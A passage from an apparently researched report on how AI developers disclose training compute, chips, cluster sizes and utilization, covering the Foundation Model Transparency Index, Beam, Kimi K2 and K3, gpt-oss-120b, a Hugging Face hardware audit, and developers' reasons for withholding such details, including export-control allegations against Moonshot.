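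Google Cloud promotes its newer Ironwood TPUs by describing how a full "superpod" of 9,216 chips can work as a single machine for pretraining. This describes what a customer could do with the product. It isn't evidence that Google trained Gemini 3 or Gemini 4 on one superpod, or on Ironwood chips at all. The Gemini 2.5 report, by contrast, links a chip type and a pod size to a named family of models. Suppliers also comment on their customers' models, as Nvidia did with GPT-6 Astra, but a supplier's comment isn't a disclosure by the developer.

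### The compute indicators in the Transparency Index

Wan and colleagues ask for only one significant figure, so a developer could earn the point for total compute by stating "5 × 10²⁵ FLOP" and explaining how it measured this.

| Indicator | What the developer must give | Points among the five |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final run | Total FLOP across all training stages | None |
| Compute including research | Total FLOP including experiments | None |
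| Duration | Calendar time and hardware hours | None |
| Hardware | Type and number of chips | None |
| Provider | Who supplied the hardware | Google, Meta, xAI |
| Energy | Total for training | None |
| Carbon | Total for training | Meta |
| Water | Total for training | None |
| Internal allocation | Share of compute for each team | None |

Of the other eight companies, IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, each earned all nine points. DeepSeek earned four, for disclosing its provider, hardware, training duration and internal allocation. AI21 Labs earned two, Alibaba and Amazon one each, and Midjourney and Mistral none. The average was 26%.

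The companies with full marks had much less to disclose. IBM put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at $10 million, and Writer put the cost of its own model at $7–8 million. IBM is also rare in publishing the costs outside the final pretraining run. It spent $2 million on that run, $2 million on searching for good training settings, $2 million on post-training and $4 million on processing data. Wan and colleagues observe that the developers who disclose the least are those whose models used the most compute, by Epoch AI's estimates.

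The Index has no indicator for utilization, and a developer can earn the hardware point without describing the interconnect. A company could therefore get full marks on compute while publishing less about its cluster than Meta did in 2024.

A low score for a company that sent no answers could mean that the researchers had missed something. To reduce this risk, they also ran an AI agent over the sources they had searched. Among the indicators on how a model was built, which include compute, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on at most one per company. Every company could contest its score before publication.

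### Why the average score fell

The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. The paper's abstract gives the 2025 average as 40, and the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), rounds it to 41. Not all of the drop reflects a change in how companies behave.

The researchers rewrote the test. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, nine stayed the same, and 36 were changed, split or merged versions of old ones. Several of those became harder. For example, a company could once earn a point with almost any description of what its model can do, but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. A few changes made points easier to get. A developer that rents its hardware can now earn the energy point by explaining what information its provider hasn't given it.

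The set of companies also changed. Four of the 13 were new to the Index: DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The nine that had also taken part in 2024 averaged about 49, so leaving out the newcomers removes roughly half of the drop.

Companies also became less cooperative. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies that the researchers contacted submitted reports, and many of them revealed previously unpublished facts. In 2025, only seven of 23 submitted reports. Stanford CRFM (2025) lists Google, OpenAI and Meta among the seven. Scores rose by almost ten points on average after companies responded to their first results, so a score partly reflects how much effort a company put into the exercise.

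Some of the fall reflects companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Among the developers covered here, Anthropic lost five points, Google six, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29, but the new indicators make it hard to tell how much of each loss came from disclosing less.

The compute indicators are a better guide than the total because they changed little. The main change was that they distinguished more clearly between compute for the final run and compute for development. Stricter wording therefore doesn't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic scored nothing on compute. For most of the nine facts, their entries contain no figure that a more lenient researcher could have accepted.

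### Which facts each developer gave

In the table below, "no point" means that the developer did not meet the Index's standard. The hardware point requires both type and number, and the duration point requires both calendar time and hardware hours, so a developer with "no point" for either may still have published one of the two required facts. "Not asked" means that the Index has no indicator for that fact.

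| Developer | Document | Chip type | Number | Duration | Utilization | Interconnect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 report, July 2025 | TPU v5p | At least two pods of 8,960 | Not given | No MFU; computing 93.4% of the time | Several data centers; no link speeds |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro model card, November 2025 | TPU, generation not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
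| OpenAI | Index entry for o3, December 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not asked | Not asked |
| Anthropic | Index entry for Claude 4, December 2025 | Withheld as proprietary | Withheld as proprietary | Withheld as proprietary | Not asked | Not asked |
| xAI | Index score for Grok 3, December 2025 | No point | No point | No point | Not asked | Not asked |
| Meta | Index score for Llama 4, December 2025 | No point | No point | No point | Not asked | Not asked |

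## 2025 and 2026: what open-weight developers publish

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters and work out how many it uses for each token. The architecture method then needs only the number of training tokens. But the download normally doesn't include which chips trained the model, how many there were or how long they ran. Outsiders mostly depend on the developer for those facts, and open-weight developers differ widely in what they publish.

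### Beam's pretraining

The most detailed recent account is the *Beam Model Technical Report*, which Reflection published in November 2026. Reflection pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, using 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs for 21.9 days. The architecture method gives:

6 × 23.4 × 10⁹ × 23.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The hardware method is also possible, because the Reflection Team states which peak speed it used (2,250 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers) along with the average MFU of 18% and the goodput of 77%:

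6,144 × 21.9 × 86,400 × 2,250 × 10¹² × 0.18 × 0.77 ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The second result is about 8% higher. Rounding in the MFU accounts for up to a third of that, and the rest may come from the 1.7 days when the cluster was doing other work. The team says its goodput figure includes those days, but if the figure excludes them, the correct duration is 20.2 days and the hardware result drops to 3.3 × 10²⁴.

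The introduction gives an MFU of 21% and a goodput of 92.3%, but the MFU describes speed during steady running, and the goodput covers only the last fifth of the steps, after a planned relaunch with many fixes. Before the relaunch, goodput was 73.2%. Multiplying the introduction's two figures overstates the lasting work by 40%.

Beam also shows why GPU-hours are a poor substitute for compute. Its pretraining used almost exactly as many FLOP as DeepSeek-V3's and ran on chips with 2.3 times the peak 16-bit speed, yet it took 3.2 million GPU-hours, compared with 2.7 million for DeepSeek-V3. Averaged over Beam's full 21.9 days of pretraining, each GB300 did about 290 trillion FLOP/s of useful work, compared with 340 trillion for each of DeepSeek's older H800s. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, while Reflection used mainly 16-bit numbers. Reflection's GPU-hours also include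 all lost time, which DeepSeek's may not.

Training also had to recover from interruptions 103 times, or once per 1,200 GPU-days. Llama 3 had one unexpected interruption per 2,100 GPU-days, though the two teams may not have counted the same events. The Reflection Team had expected frequent interruptions based on its earlier runs, and concluded that their frequency depended more on the cluster than on the team's own software.

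The median recovery took 9.7 minutes to reach the first new step. At that rate, 103 recoveries would take about 17 hours, but the run lost around five days. Repeated work, other uses of the cluster and longer outages must account for most of the difference. The team mentions several power failures that made its entire fleet unusable, but doesn't say how many happened during this run. The slow return to full speed after each restart added further delay, and in 19 cases training crashed again before reaching full speed.

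After pretraining, a shorter stage called midtraining taught the model to handle longer texts. It took about 94 hours. The median MFU was 13.7% with texts of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with texts of 512,000. Some of that drop is probably an artifact of the FLOP count, which excludes attention. Excluding it makes little difference in pretraining (about 2%), but with very long texts, attention is a good deal of the work the GPUs have to do.

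### Why one chip count no longer describes the run

Reflection's reinforcement learning campaign ran for about four weeks on roughly 10,500 GB300s. Multiplying the two gives about 294,000 GPU-days, more than twice the 135,000 for pretraining.

The comparison needs two corrections. First, 10,500 is a peak, as the campaign consisted of twelve separate jobs and the team resized the cluster during it. Second, and more important, only 1,920 of the GPUs were updating the model at the peak. The other 8,576 were running it to produce attempts at tasks, which developers call rollouts. Over four weeks, the GPUs updating the model could have contributed at most 54,000 GPU-days, or 40% of the pretraining figure.

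Producing attempts takes so many GPUs because the tasks are long. In software engineering, for example, the model reads files, runs commands, looks at the results and tries again. The median attempt took about 12 minutes, but 2% took more than an hour, and about one training step in five included an attempt that had run for over six hours. If the whole cluster had waited for the slowest attempt, most of it would have sat idle. Reflection therefore had one group of GPUs keep producing attempts while the other updated the model from those already finished. The first group received new parameters after every update.

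Suppose an outsider knew only the number of GPUs and the four weeks, and applied the usual 40% MFU:

10,500 × 28 × 86,400 × 2,250 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is seven times the pretraining compute, and more than twice the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. It is almost certainly far too high for the updates alone. If the 1,920 GPUs ran continuously at the midtraining MFU, they performed between 0.8 and 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the pretraining compute. Even this estimate may be too high, because the team repeated more calculations to save memory than in pretraining, which lowers MFU.

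Whether to include the compute spent on producing attempts is partly a matter of definition, though there is a good case for including it because the model can't learn without them. But the architecture method doesn't estimate this compute well either. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about 2 FLOP per active parameter instead of 6. The model also processes far more tokens than it writes, because at each turn it receives the conversation so far plus the latest results from its tools. The GPUs keep earlier calculations in memory and could reuse them for over 94% of this input, yet for much of the run the remaining new input still contained more tokens than the model's output. After a parameter update, the GPUs also had to recompute the earlier conversation at the next turn.

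Some of this work did not contribute to training, because the system discarded attempts that missed their deadlines and restarted attempts from the beginning if the GPU producing them failed. For many tasks, a separate judge model also reviewed solutions that had passed the automatic tests, to catch cheating.

Goodput is also harder to define for the RL campaign, because a single failure didn't always stop the whole job as it does in pretraining. The system could replace a failed group of GPUs that were generating attempts while the rest kept running. Only about 16% of failures hit the part that updates the model, which forced a full restart. To limit the damage, the team saved a 14.5-terabyte checkpoint every two steps, compared with a 7.7-terabyte checkpoint every 250 steps in pretraining. The system resolved 89 of 99 recorded failures without help. The Reflection Team warns that this success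 rate doesn't show how much work survived, and its goodput table covers only pretraining and midtraining.

It is unclear even what "the RL run" includes. According to the abstract, a four-week run produced more than 100 million attempts. According to the section on RL infrastructure, the twelve jobs produced more than 80 million, and the total passes 100 million only when preparatory runs and a later stage are included. That later stage merged two versions of the model, one trained for technical tasks and one for conversation and safety. The table of GPU deployments has a row for pretraining and one for the technical RL campaign, but none for midtraining, the conversational version or the merger.

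For a model like Beam, a reader needs at least the chip count and duration of each stage, and for RL, how many GPUs update the model and how many only run it. Reflection discloses most of this for its two largest stages, which is more than other developers have done.

### Totals, plans and inherited training

In August 2025, OpenAI reported a total of 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss-120b, which could mean 1,000 GPUs for 88 days or 10,000 for nine. At 40% of the 16-bit peak, that comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Beam's figures show why that estimate is uncertain, since OpenAI's total can't be divided between pretraining and RL. If a large share of the hours went into generating attempts during RL, an MFU typical of pretraining doesn't apply to them. Still, OpenAI disclosed more about the hardware used to train this free model than about the hardware used for o3.

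Developers of fully open models, who release their data and code along with the weights, have usually disclosed more. Olmo 3, for example, reports the team's tuning runs.

Published figures may also describe a plan. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a mixture-of-experts model with 33 billion active parameters, gives a budget of about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 GPUs. The developers used this budget to choose the model's size before training. If a B200 has the peak speed that Reflection assumed for its GPUs, an MFU of 20–40% gives 1.4 to 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for 7 to 14 trillion tokens. The actual run could have been shorter or longer, so a database that lists its duration as 70 days could be wrong.

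When a developer adapts another company's model, its own GPU figures cover only part of the training. The Indian company Gnani adapted Nemotron 3 Nano, the smallest of Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 models discussed here, for eight Indian languages. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) describe how they kept all 52 of Nvidia's layers, enlarged the vocabulary, continued the pretraining, and then applied fine-tuning and RL. A reader who wants the total behind the released model therefore needs Nvidia's figures for the original as well as Gnani's.

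Those figures must be for the right model in the family. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on another group of open models, lists Nano as activating about 3 billion parameters per token and the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra as activating 55 billion. Training Ultra therefore takes about 17 times as much compute as training Nano on the same number of tokens.

### Kimi K2 and K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, in July 2025. Its report, *Kimi K2* (2025), has a short section on the training cluster. Moonshot used H800 GPUs, as DeepSeek had for V3. Each server had eight GPUs, and each GPU had a 400-gigabit link to the other servers. The section doesn't give the total number of GPUs or the length of the training run.

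The compute is still easy to estimate. With 32.6 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, the architecture method gives 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than for DeepSeek-V3. Moonshot also disclosed the number format, which can double a GPU-hour estimate. It compressed some stored values to 8 bits but decided against 8-bit arithmetic because early tests suggested that it might harm the model. The 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s therefore applies, and at an MFU of 30–50% the run would have needed 1.7 to 2.8 million GPU-hours.

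The size of the cluster has to be inferred. Moonshot designed the training to run on any multiple of 32 servers, or 256 GPUs, because the number of available machines tends to change during a project. The minimum was 256 GPUs, because one copy of the model, with the running totals used to update it, took up about 6 terabytes spread over that many. Training on only 256 GPUs would have taken nine to 15 months, so Moonshot almost certainly used several times as many. On 2,048, the size of DeepSeek's cluster, the run would have taken 35 to 58 days. The design sets no maximum, and its flexibility suggests that the number of GPUs may have varied during training.

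The launch post for Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, names no training chip and gives no GPU count or training duration (Kimi, 2026). It refers readers to a separate technical report for further details of the training. *Kimi K3*, a set of notes on that report by Diogenes / Oratis, puts the active parameters at 104.2 billion, which implies about 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP per trillion training tokens. If K3 was trained on as many tokens as K2, its pretraining took nearly 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times K2's. That token count is a guess, and NVIDIA's *kimi k3*, a catalog page based on Moonshot's model card, lists the size of the training data as "Undisclosed".

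The launch post mentions chips in contexts other than training. Moonshot tested K3's programming skills by having it speed up code for Nvidia's Hopper GPUs and for chips from an unnamed second vendor. It also ran some benchmarks on H20s, and it recommends serving the model on groups of 64 or more accelerators. These details show some of the hardware that Moonshot could use in 2026, but not what K3 trained on.

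The table sets K3's launch post beside four models whose estimated compute is almost the same.

| Model | Chip | Cluster size and time | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | H800 | 2,048 GPUs; 2.7 million GPU-hours | 3.3 × 10²⁴ for pretraining |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | H800 | Neither given in the cluster section | 3.0 × 10²⁴ for pretraining |
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | H100 | 2.1 million GPU-hours | About 3 × 10²⁴ in total, at an assumed 40% MFU |
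| Kimi K3 launch post, July 2026 | Not given | Not given | Can't be estimated from the post |
| Beam, November 2026 | GB300 | 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, then up to about 10,500 for four weeks | 3.3 × 10²⁴ for pretraining |

### GLM, Qwen and DeepSeek-V4

Even the make of chip that the other large Chinese developers use can be hard to establish. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) searched for mentions of training hardware in the documents that accompany popular models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Among the notable labs, they found Huawei's Ascend chips only in the training documentation of Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM series.

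DeepSeek stands out because it had described its V3 cluster so fully. News reports suggest that it trained V4 on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but Ríos and colleagues found no mention of training on Huawei's Ascend chips in DeepSeek's model cards or technical reports. They note that some information of this kind appears only in Chinese-language announcements. They rely on reports that Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, uses both Nvidia's chips and its own T-Head series, but they don't link either to a particular Qwen model.

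DeepSeek reportedly serves V4 to customers on Huawei's Ascend 950. This is significant for China's chip industry, but it doesn't show which chips V4 was trained on, because a model trained entirely on Nvidia GPUs could also be served on Ascend chips.

### Hugging Face's audit

These findings come from a much larger study by Ríos and colleagues, who examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in early May 2026. They checked up to three sources for each model: the model card, the linked paper and the code repository. They used software to search for terms associated with each chip maker. Strong evidence could settle a case immediately, and a language model decided cases where the evidence was weaker.

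The training hardware could not be identified for at least 40% of the models. Nvidia was by far the most common chip maker, with 1,581 of the 3,876 models in the published count, or 41%. All other chip makers together account for less than a fifth.

For comparison, the audit cites Epoch AI's database of notable models, which lists training hardware for 38% of the closed ones. The audit adds that the share of closed developers who report it themselves must be lower, since some entries rely on other sources. Open-weight models seem to do better, with up to 60% showing some sign of their training hardware, but the two figures measure different things. Epoch AI selects models for their importance, while Hugging Face's list ranks them by downloads, which favors small models that are cheap to run. The audit also accepted evidence that would not normally count as a hardware disclosure.

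The best example is CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs, which the audit treats as strong evidence of Nvidia training hardware. Model cards often include sample code that loads the model onto a "cuda" device, but that code is meant for the user's computer. The term isn't specific to Nvidia either, because PyTorch, the most widely used software for training models, also uses it for AMD's GPUs. Other terms on the list have similar weaknesses. The audit counts Apple's Core ML and Intel's OpenVINO as signals, though developers mainly use both to run finished models. It also treats one component of JAX as a sign of TPUs, though JAX runs on GPUs too.

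Even a correct match reveals little. "Nvidia" could mean anything from a single gaming card to Beam's 96 racks, and the hardware formula needs a chip type, a chip count and a duration. The share of models with a usable disclosure must be well below 60%, although the audit doesn't measure it.

The audit could have undercounted disclosures too. It didn't track the smaller chip makers Cerebras and SambaNova, so it could have missed models that openly credit those companies' hardware, such as Cerebras's own. It would also have missed facts published only in a blog post or press release. These omissions probably affect few models, whereas CUDA appears in many repositories.

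Ríos and colleagues want developers to disclose hardware because a model may behave differently on chips unlike those it trained on. Different chips add numbers in different orders, and because computers round at each step, the order slightly changes the result. Over many layers, these differences can alter what a model writes. As an example, they cite Epoch AI tests in which GLM-4.6 scored from roughly 0% to 85% on the same science questions, depending on which company was serving it. A score near zero looks more like the result of a faulty setup than of rounding, but a user who doesn't know the original hardware has one less way to find the fault.

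## Why developers withhold cluster details

Few developers have explained why their reports omit hardware details. OpenAI cited competition and safety in the GPT-4 report. The Transparency Index's entry for Anthropic lists competitive advantage and intellectual property, but the Index's researchers drafted that entry and Anthropic only had the chance to contest it. Most other explanations are guesses by outsiders.

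David Robusto, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, studied what five US companies disclosed about seven models. In a January 2025 interview for Tech Brew's *Report points to gaps in what tech companies share about AI models*, he suggested that documenting every update takes too much time and that rivals might reverse-engineer a model from the details. He also saw "a large competitive advantage" in secrecy generally.

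Lack of time is a weak explanation for missing hardware details. OpenAI needed only one figure, in GPU-hours, to summarize the training of gpt-oss-120b, and Anthropic had time to write a 120-page system card for Claude 4. But Robusto's related finding of "documentation drift", in which companies document each successive update less, does fit Google's habit of referring readers from one model card to another.

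### What a rival could learn

A rival who knows the chip type, chip count, duration and MFU can calculate the training compute, and from that the approximate cost. It is much harder to get from there to the model's design. DeepMind research from 2022 suggested a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Putting that into the architecture method gives 6 × 20 × parameters², so:

parameters ≈ √(training compute ÷ 120)

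Estimating parameter count from training compute gives about 560 billion for Llama 3 405B, roughly 40% too many. The same method gives 166 billion for DeepSeek-V3, which uses only 37 billion per token. Someone who knew only the training compute of a modern mixture-of-experts model could roughly estimate its cost but would know little about how to build it.

Competitors can also learn from the individual figures. Chip count and training duration indicate how soon a developer could train its next model and how much capacity it could spare for customers in the meantime. MFU shows other engineers what is achievable. If a team running at 30% learns that a rival reaches 45% on the same chips, it knows it could cut its GPU-hours by a third, although it would still have to work out how.

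Published methods are far more useful to a competitor than the number of GPUs. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* traces several parts of Moonshot's model to DeepSeek's papers, including how it compresses stored attention data and how it shares work among experts, which Moonshot then improved. Moonshot reported that its changes to architecture, data and training together let K3 reach K2's loss with 2.5 times less compute, and it published many of the methods behind that gain.

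According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Moonshot released fast code for the forward pass of its new attention mechanism but not for the backward pass, which training also needs. That looks like an ordinary commercial decision. Competition is a less convincing explanation for why the K3 launch post doesn't name the training chip.

Rivals also seem to want a model's outputs more than its hardware specifications. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fake accounts to generate more than 16 million interactions with Claude, according to a Reuters story in The Standard, *US accuses Chinas Moonshot of stealing from Anthropics Fable*. Training one model on another's outputs, which is called distillation, requires no knowledge of the original cluster.

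The competitive reason may still be true. Developers that released figures in late 2026 acknowledged that disclosure puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Withholding the figures has almost no downside, since few customers choose a model by its MFU, so even a small advantage is enough to justify withholding them.

### Why some developers publish anyway

Withholding cluster details conceals less when a model's weights are public, because outsiders then know the parameter count and need only the number of training tokens to estimate the compute. Meta also had less reason to worry about disclosing details of Llama 3's cluster, because it earned its money from advertising, which a rival's cheaper training run did not directly threaten.

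Companies that sell chips or cloud services have a reason to name the hardware they train on, because they want to show that it produces good models, but they have little reason to describe the cluster. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) names the MI300X and MI325X GPUs made by AMD, which competes with Nvidia, and describes training with Primus, AMD's own software. Its section on training infrastructure doesn't give the number of GPUs. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro also contains general praise for TPUs but no count.

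Other developers had more specific reasons for disclosing details. Engineering Group published its compute calculation for EngGPT2 to show that the model was far below an EU threshold. IBM and Writer sell to businesses, which often want documentation before they buy. Both companies' training runs were also too small for the details to have much strategic value.

Recruiting and reputation probably matter too, though their influence is hard to test. DeepSeek became famous partly because its report showed how little compute V3's final run had needed, and showing engineers interesting work helps a company hire them. Reflection published an MFU of 21% and a long account of crashes, which are unlikely to attract customers but could impress people who run clusters. If reputation is the motive, developers should disclose most while establishing themselves and less once they have succeeded. DeepSeek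 fits that pattern, but Meta doesn't, because it was already one of the world's largest technology companies when it published the Llama 3 report.

### Do cluster facts endanger anyone?

OpenAI's safety argument is difficult to apply to a chip count. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs access to a capable model, and knowing how many GPUs trained it doesn't provide that access. Published methods can help a capable team build a similar model. Releasing the weights is riskier still, because anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's supervision and retrain it to weaken its safeguards.

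An indirect version of the argument is that a published compute total lets companies and governments estimate roughly how much they must spend to catch up, which could speed up a race to build more dangerous systems. This is somewhat persuasive, but it depends on the total being hard to estimate by other means. It also gives little reason to withhold MFU or failure rates once the total is public.

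Theft and sabotage are more serious concerns, but a thief or saboteur would mostly need other facts. Someone trying to steal weights would want to know where the developer stores them and which software controls access. A saboteur would want to know the site's location, its power supply and the weak points of its network. A detailed network plan could help an attacker because one failure can stop a synchronous run. Meta published its chip count, MFU and failure counts without naming the site. It also described the network and storage in much more detail than a compute estimate requires, and a more cautious developer could have left that part out.

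The record doesn't suggest that security determined what companies withheld. The Gemini 2.5 report explains how Google's system detects faulty chips and recovers from failures but omits the number of pods, which would interest a saboteur less. OpenAI disclosed GPU-hours for gpt-oss-120b, which it gave away, but not for o3, which it sold access to. Competition explains that choice better than security does, because if GPU-hours were dangerous in themselves, the case for secrecy would be stronger for the model that anyone can download and alter.

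### Export controls and the allegations about Kimi K3

A Chinese developer can have a much stronger reason to withhold these details. The United States requires a license to sell Nvidia's most powerful chips to China, so a developer that named such a chip in a technical report would give evidence against itself and its supplier.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. On July 22, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia GB300s, the chip Reflection used for Beam. He added that it had also accessed GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Stan, *White House*, 2026). He said this broke US export rules, and in the same post accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was considering sanctions and adding Moonshot to a trade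 blacklist.

Kratsios's allegation about chips was narrower than much of the coverage suggested. He stated as fact that Moonshot had bought servers and had access in Thailand, but he called their use for training "likely", and the sentence that reporters quoted refers to Moonshot's models in general. Headlines turned this into a claim that banned chips had trained K3. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, noted that Kratsios presented no evidence that Moonshot had used Fable's outputs in K3. Published accounts of his post include no evidence for the chip allegation either.

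Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded". China's Commerce Ministry, asked later about the distillation claims and the threatened sanctions, said the US accusations lack evidence and called them a double standard. CSET's English translation of the answer, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, doesn't mention the GB300s.

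The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security was by then formally investigating whether Chinese firms like Moonshot were getting advanced US chips, according to *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* (Schwartz). An official said talks about blacklisting Moonshot were preliminary. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that Moonshot had circumvented Chinese import controls as well as US export controls. If so, naming the chips could cause the company trouble with both governments.

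Moonshot's public code doesn't show which chips the company used to train K3. Its attention code requires Nvidia GPUs of the Hopper generation or newer, and its library for communication between experts sends data over NVLink. Both GB300s and the H800s that trained K2 meet these requirements. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* and *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the two detailed accounts of K3's 47-page technical report, don't name a training chip, but both are selective, so the report itself may name one.

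In November, Bloomberg reported on financing documents for another deal, summarized in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026). According to the documents, Moonshot had agreed in August to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips in the western Chinese city of Qingyang for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million). The servers' owner, which describes itself on its website as a drone distributor, had bought them from a firm that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Moonshot disputed the documents and said it had no business relationship with the owner. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot.

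Even if the documents are accurate, these servers can't have trained K3, which came out the month before. There are also too few of them. With the usual eight GPUs each, 32 servers hold 256 GPUs. If a B300 has the peak speed that Reflection assumed for a GB300, those GPUs would need about 16 months at 40% MFU to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the rough estimate for K3's pretraining.

The deal does illustrate why a developer might protect its suppliers. Bloomberg estimated that the price was about 350% above the US rate, and publicity might shut down a supply chain of this kind. Moonshot also had future models to consider. A week after Kratsios's post, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reported that the company wanted more of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B300 and GB300, for a much larger successor.

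The timing of Chinese disclosures fits this explanation. DeepSeek and Moonshot named their chips when they trained on H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules of the time. In February 2026, a senior US official claimed that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's most advanced chip. DeepSeek then disclosed no training hardware for V4, and Moonshot named none when it launched K3.

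Still, a company that withholds these details hasn't necessarily broken the rules. A developer that used only permitted chips might want to hide how few it had, or avoid drawing attention to a legal source that the US government could cut off. US developers withhold the same facts even though they have no reason to fear these rules.

### Runs that are harder to describe

Developers may omit some details because training has become more complex. Google has spread runs over several data centers since Gemini 1.0, and Anthropic uses three kinds of accelerator. A single chip count can be misleading in such cases, which is a good reason not to publish one, but a developer could instead publish a short table with the hours for each type of chip.

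Reinforcement learning (RL) makes it less clear what counts as part of a run. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection resized the group of GPUs updating the model across five configurations without restarting from an earlier state. Moonshot's procedure for K3 is even harder to reduce to one figure, because it used RL to train nine complete models, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort. It then trained a final model to reproduce what the nine had learned. A fair total would include all ten stages and the pretraining they started from.

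Continued pretraining raises a similar problem. When a developer keeps training last year's model on new data, the full history may involve several clusters and generations of chips. Reflection partly addressed this by reporting its stages separately, so the problem is manageable for a developer that wants to publish.

### Contracts, lawsuits and investors

Supplier contracts could forbid disclosure. The Index's entry for Anthropic says the split of the company's computing between providers is confidential. A cloud company may not want other customers to learn how much capacity or what discount a large client received. Without seeing the contracts, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic is unable to publish the split or prefers not to.

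Litigation explains secrecy about training data better than secrecy about clusters. Authors and publishers have sued AI developers for copying their work, and a list of sources could help them in court. The number of GPUs wouldn't show whether a developer had copied a particular book. A lawyer might still advise a company to publish as little as possible about training, including the hardware it used.

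Investors can give a developer reasons to disclose cluster details or to withhold them. A company selling shares has to describe its main risks, which for an AI developer could include its supply of chips. But an inaccurate number in a blog post can create legal problems if investors rely on it. Moonshot was planning to list in Hong Kong in early 2027, so it had reason to be careful about what it named and what it denied.

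The move from research papers to system cards mainly affects where information appears. Readers wouldn't normally expect a safety document to cover network switches in detail. But Meta listed its GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 in a model card, so the format didn't force developers to omit them. Google did disclose less detail after Gemini 2.5, at the same time as it changed formats.

### What explains the timing

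Competition best explains why developers disclosed less from 2023. ChatGPT had turned language models into a mass-market product in November 2022, and OpenAI refused to disclose such details in a report four months later. Google followed in May with a much less detailed account of PaLM 2. But the change was larger for model size and training data than for hardware. OpenAI had already omitted the number of chips in 2020, when it published GPT-3's parameter and token counts.

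Safety concerns explain less of the timing because they existed before developers began withholding these details. In 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing GPT-2's full weights over fears of misuse, but it still published the model's size. One could argue that GPT-4 was capable enough to justify more caution, but OpenAI has never made that argument about hardware in particular.

Most of the other reasons can explain only why developers continued to withhold cluster details. Long RL runs can't have caused OpenAI's refusal to disclose them, because the company released its first reasoning model well afterward, in September 2024. The best-known copyright suits over books and news articles also came after the refusal. Export controls explain a separate change among Chinese developers in 2026. None of these reasons explains well why Meta disclosed far less about Llama 4 than it had about Llama 3 less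 than a year earlier, even though both models were open-weight and Meta's business had not changed.

Disclosure has declined among the large US developers that once published more, but not across the field as a whole. The Beam report of November 2026 describes a cluster in more detail than any developer of a large model did before 2024. The field is better described as divided between developers, though not between open and closed models. OpenAI disclosed training hours for one model and withheld them for another in the same year, and DeepSeek stopped naming its training chips while continuing to release its weights.

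Disclosure also varies with scale. Llama 3 405B, from July 2024, still appears to be the largest model whose developer fully described the training cluster, and Beam's pretraining used far less compute than Llama 3 405B's.

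## How outsiders estimate training compute without disclosure

When a developer withholds the chip count, duration or utilization of a training run, outsiders have to find those numbers elsewhere or infer compute from something that varies with it. Epoch AI publishes many of these estimates and sorts them by reliability. It expects the true value to be within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, 10 of a "likely" one and 31 of a "speculative" one, each with 90% probability.

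### A leak: GPT-4

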